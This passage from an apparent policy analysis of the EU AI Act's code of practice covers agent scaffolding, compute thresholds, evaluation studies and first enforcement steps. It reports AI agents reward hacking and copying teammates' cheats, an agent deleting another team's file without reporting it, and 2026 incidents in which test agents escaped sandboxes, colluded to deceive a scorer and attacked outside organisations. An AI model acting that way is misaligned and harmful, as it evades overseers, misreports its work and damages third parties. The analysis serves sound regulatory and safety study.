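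The Commission's indicative test for such a change is whether the firm's modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25. If the original model has systemic risk and the firm cannot determine or estimate its training computation, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

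Scaffolding needs no training, so it doesn't count towards this threshold, however much it improves the agent. The threshold is only indicative and the guidelines do not mention scaffolding, so a regulator could argue that an exceptionally good agent significantly changes the model's capabilities. That argument seems unlikely to succeed. The guidelines treat a company that builds a model into a product as a possible provider of the *system*, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become model providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they pass the one-third threshold.

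The reasoning behind the threshold is harder to apply to agents. The Commission wants the systemic-risk duties to fall on a firm that makes a very large modification, because the original provider could not reasonably foresee the change in risk. An unusual agent might be just as hard to foresee, but its builder takes on none of those duties. Under the guidelines, the Commission may change its approach as technology and the market develop.

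A firm can also become a model's provider without doing any training. Suppose a developer supplies its model to the firm outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU market. If the firm still builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU, the European Commission considers the firm to be the model's provider. A company that wrote only the scaffolding could then have to assess a model with systemic risk that it did not train, because it brought the model into the EU and not because it wrote the scaffolding.

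### What each side obtained

The final text meets several of the model providers' practical requests, but it does not limit testing and mitigation to the model layer, which was their main request.

| Request | Outcome in the final Code |
|---|---|
| Model providers: remove testing in deployment scenarios | No. Tests must match expected scaffolding and tools |
| Model providers: no duty to make customers test | Yes. The third draft had already dropped it |
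| Model providers: label the sources of risk as voluntary | No, though the listed sources are only "potential" ones |
| Microsoft: make the assessment of manipulation optional | No, but the description no longer refers to integration into a system |
| Microsoft: narrow the monitoring of deployed systems | Partly. Providers must monitor their own systems; logging and collecting reports of misuse are examples |
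| First draft: test a system that reveals "maximum potential" | Partly. Tests must match misuse actors and expected use |
| All three drafts: possible separate measures for agents | No. Techniques for safe "ecosystems of AI agents" are one example of a safeguard |

Supporters of a wider scope gained something between March and July 2025, when scaffolding moved from text meant for a recital into Appendix 3.2, which providers must follow during a full assessment. The result is fairly close to a compromise in which providers test what they can reproduce in a laboratory, but not their customers' actual products.

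### Criticism from legal scholars

Gardhouse and colleagues make the most detailed criticism of how the Code handles agents, but they call its requirements on performance "comparatively comprehensive and adaptive". They think its combination of testing, risk scenarios, outside evaluators and repeated assessment is well suited to finding out what agents can do. Their doubts are mainly about agents in unfamiliar settings and what providers can do once they find a problem.

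Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the first doubt with an experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had Claude run a vending machine. Claude lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. Anthropic improved the models and the oversight tools, and a later version did much better in the company's own offices. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the researchers could not have anticipated all the ways customers would find to derail it.

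This is a problem for matching evaluations to the expected use context, because a provider can reproduce an agent's scaffolding and tools exactly and still get a misleading result if the people around the agent behave differently. The Code partly addresses this by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and evaluations whose results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the laboratory. The experiment was also about reliability in a small shop, and customers' behaviour matters less when testing whether a model can break into a network. The criticism matters more for loss of control, where testers need to know how a model will behave as well as what it can do.

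Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that many of the Code's safeguards work best against single harmful requests. A filter may catch a question about making a weapon but miss an agent that gradually steers someone's financial decisions over dozens of reasonable-looking conversations. However, the safeguards the Code lists are only examples, and Measure 5.1 requires protection that is appropriate to the risk and robust against attempts to defeat it. A provider could monitor whole sequences of actions, and would have to if nothing weaker were appropriate. But the Code contains little guidance on how to do this, so much depends on the provider's judgement.

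Their objection about control after release is harder to answer. They acknowledge that limiting access or releasing a model in stages may keep it from some malicious users, but say these measures give the provider no influence over how people build agents once they have access. This is right about models that people have downloaded, but it overstates the problem for models that customers reach through a provider's own servers, since the provider can block an account, restrict a tool or withdraw the model.

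Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight should shift towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tools, because interactions between agents create new risks of misalignment. The Code can address some of these risks. It lists collusion and conflict between AI systems as possible sources of risk, and a provider that plans a product with several cooperating agents has to test its model in an equivalent arrangement. The Code works less well when an independent firm coordinates models from three developers. Each developer might have to test its own model with similar software if it knew about the product, but the firm that wrote the software and can change it has no duties under the Code.

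## Evidence from evaluations and the first enforcement steps

Testing a model with realistic scaffolding and tools takes a provider time and money, so the case for requiring it depends partly on how much they change the results. Researchers can measure this by keeping the model fixed and varying the software around it, the computing power it can use or the other agents it works with. Some of these changes made almost no difference, but one made the length of task a model could complete about seven times longer.

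### The same model in different set-ups

For software engineering, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming faults to repair, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers the scaffold the biggest single influence on overall performance. In February 2026 it upgraded its own scaffolding, test environments and token limits (a token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes), and models then did significantly better, according to the change log in its *SWE-bench Verified*. Because Epoch AI changed all three at once, it is unclear how much the scaffolding contributed.

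Specialised scaffolding does not always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding agents with two general-purpose METR scaffolds, a plain action loop and one that added an adviser before every action. Neither company's agent outperformed METR's scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

These findings are compatible if a poor scaffold limits a model's performance and a competent one brings out most of its capability. A provider could then learn a lot from one well-built test agent, without copying every customer's product. However, METR compared only two models, and a scaffold built for attacking networks might still do better than a general one.

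The computing budget can matter more than which good scaffold a model uses. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same simple scaffold and let them run far longer than usual. The researchers, most of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up the scaffold to summarise earlier steps when the text grew too long, and models could submit answers repeatedly. Each model made ten attempts at every task, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were correct.

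| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

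The gains on software tasks look small partly because evaluators already use large budgets for them. The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The study also counted a model as successful if any of its submissions was correct, which is generous for tasks where a user could not tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

That objection is weaker for cyberattacks, since an attacker usually finds out whether a break-in worked. On a set of 71 short hacking exercises, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of these exercises. It also estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task the leading models can complete with 80% reliability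 from about 2 hours of skilled human time to 14. A provider that stopped at the smaller budget could put its model in too low a risk tier, even if it gave the model the right tools.

These results also support Microsoft's complaint that this kind of testing has no obvious stopping point. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that seven models improved by a similar amount each time their computing budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no plateau observed. AISI is developing a stopping rule, a "minimum informative budget", based on whether extra computing still lets a model solve harder tasks.

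### Scaffolding and behaviour

The Code also covers a model's tendencies, and the average effect of scaffolding on these can be small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and needless refusals. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored results. A simple action loop and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question between several copies of a model and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

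One likely cause of the larger drop is that the map-reduce scaffold usually left out the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so most copies of the model received an open question. On some benchmarks, this change of format can move a score by 5 to 20 points even when the model stays the same.

Gringras attributes only 0.5% of the variation in results to the scaffold, compared with 15.1% to the choice of benchmark. The average effect obscures large changes in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A provider could cite the 0.5% figure in favour of testing the model alone, but Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration. The four benchmarks also consist of questions that a model can answer without tools, so they are weak evidence about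 network attacks or loss of control.

Other agents can have a much larger effect on behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, at a rate of 94% when the check had accepted the teammate's work. Most agents copied a cheat even when the check had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

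The Code's drafters argued that some risks appear only when models interact, and Vaid's experiments, in which agents cheated on set tasks, are direct evidence for this. A provider that tested one agent at a time would have missed much of the cheating. However, cheating on set tasks falls far short of a large-scale risk.

### Different models in the same set-up

Differences are also large when tests change the model and keep the set-up roughly the same. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without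 reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Rates also varied widely within a single company, with Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0% of runs. The exact ranking is less certain, since Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Cheating is also hard to count. AISI treats the results from its own tests as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

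The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That is plausible, but the tracker measures ordinary work and doesn't test the link. A model that scores well on cheating measures may do badly on something else. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions in the material an agent reads.

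The contrast was even sharper on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. Its builders did not plant a way in, so a model had to find one. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

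AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team defended the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The missing defenders may matter a good deal. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases on undefended networks but in 0% to 55% once researchers added AI defenders. Even in that study, the choice of model mattered most.

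The risk in these comparisons depends on both the model and its tools. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy where GPT-5.6 Sol could not, and that difference comes from the models. But neither model could have sent commands to the network without software to carry them, so without tools GPT-6.2 Astra would have achieved none of its twelve break-ins.

Since the model and the scaffold are both necessary, no experiment can divide the risk between them in shares that hold everywhere. Gringras's 0.5% depends on which scaffolds and models were in the study. Researchers who compare three similar scaffolds will find that scaffolding explains little, while those who compare the same model with and without a terminal will find that it explains nearly everything.

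The large differences between models tested in the same set-up support the part of the Code that places duties on the companies that train them. Results also vary widely between set-ups, which supports the part that calls for those companies to test with tools and generous computing budgets.

### Public benchmarks and providers' own tests

Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for such tests. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code, and checked the results against a sample labelled by human experts. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination (stating false information as fact) and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested the ability to evade human oversight, self-replicate or develop AI autonomously.

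All six benchmarks in the study consist of questions and answers, which makes the zero less surprising. Two of them, on general knowledge and social bias, supply almost nine-tenths of the questions. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and did not examine developers' private tests. They also mapped capabilities and tendencies but not affordances, so the study doesn't measure how well evaluators cover access to tools. It does show that a provider could not meet the Code's requirements with popular exam-style benchmarks alone.

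Providers' published reports go well beyond such benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its capability evaluations under biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with levels such as "High" and "Critical". It also has sections on threat modelling and on OpenAI's internal use of the models. The levels resemble the capability tiers that the Code requires, and both are hard to interpret without knowing the tools, token budget and number of attempts used in testing. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting these details and showing performance across a range of budgets instead of a single score.

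Outside testers give some of the clearest accounts of evaluation set-ups. Anthropic gave AISI two versions of Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks AISI was then using. AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

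Both the model and its set-up contribute to an incident like this. A more cautious model might have stopped, and without internet access the model could not have reached anyone. The test environments were not supposed to provide that access. The Code asks providers to match their tests to planned or foreseeable integrations, and a list of those would not have included internet access.

The incidents show a risk of realistic testing that the parties hardly discussed when they argued over the drafts. To find out what a capable attacker could do, a provider may give a model good tools and turn off its safeguards, which makes any failure of containment more dangerous. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes one way to avoid this danger. Language models simulated the whole scenario, so nothing the tested model did could affect a real computer.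 GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. However, a simulated network may not respond as a real one would.

### The AI Office's inquiries

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. OpenAI's incident happened before that date, but the duties in Article 55 had by then applied for almost a year.

On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Virkkunen did not name the companies in a speech on 14 October, but that same day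 Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

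Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office also supervises, with some exceptions, the systems that providers build on their own models. That power may not matter much for the summer incidents, because an agent built only for an internal test may not count as a system on the market. Model providers' duties are the more obvious basis for the inquiries.

### Whether the Act covers testing before release

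Some lawyers doubt that the AI Office can act on the incidents. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on models and systems before they go on the market or into service. Both incidents happened during tests, so on this reading the Act does not apply to them. Other laws, such as those against computer intrusion, might still apply.

The sources behind the Bloomberg report suggested in reply that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this some support because it requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Including "development" would have little effect if every risk before release were exempt. The exemption would also help a company much less if its test involved a model it had already released.

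A weaker reply is that the incident counts as "testing in real world conditions", which Article 2(8) does not exempt, because the agents reached real companies. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

This dispute is about when the Act applies, and it is separate from the dispute over models and systems, which is about what a provider must examine. Suppose Alder, the invented provider, tests its model with a terminal in February and the model breaks into another company's network. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office may be unable to penalise Alder for the break-in, but Alder would still have to complete a risk assessment, including tests with code execution, before releasing the model in March. If the lawyers are wrong, Alder could face a fine for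 the break-in, but it would not become any more responsible for testing the agents its customers build.
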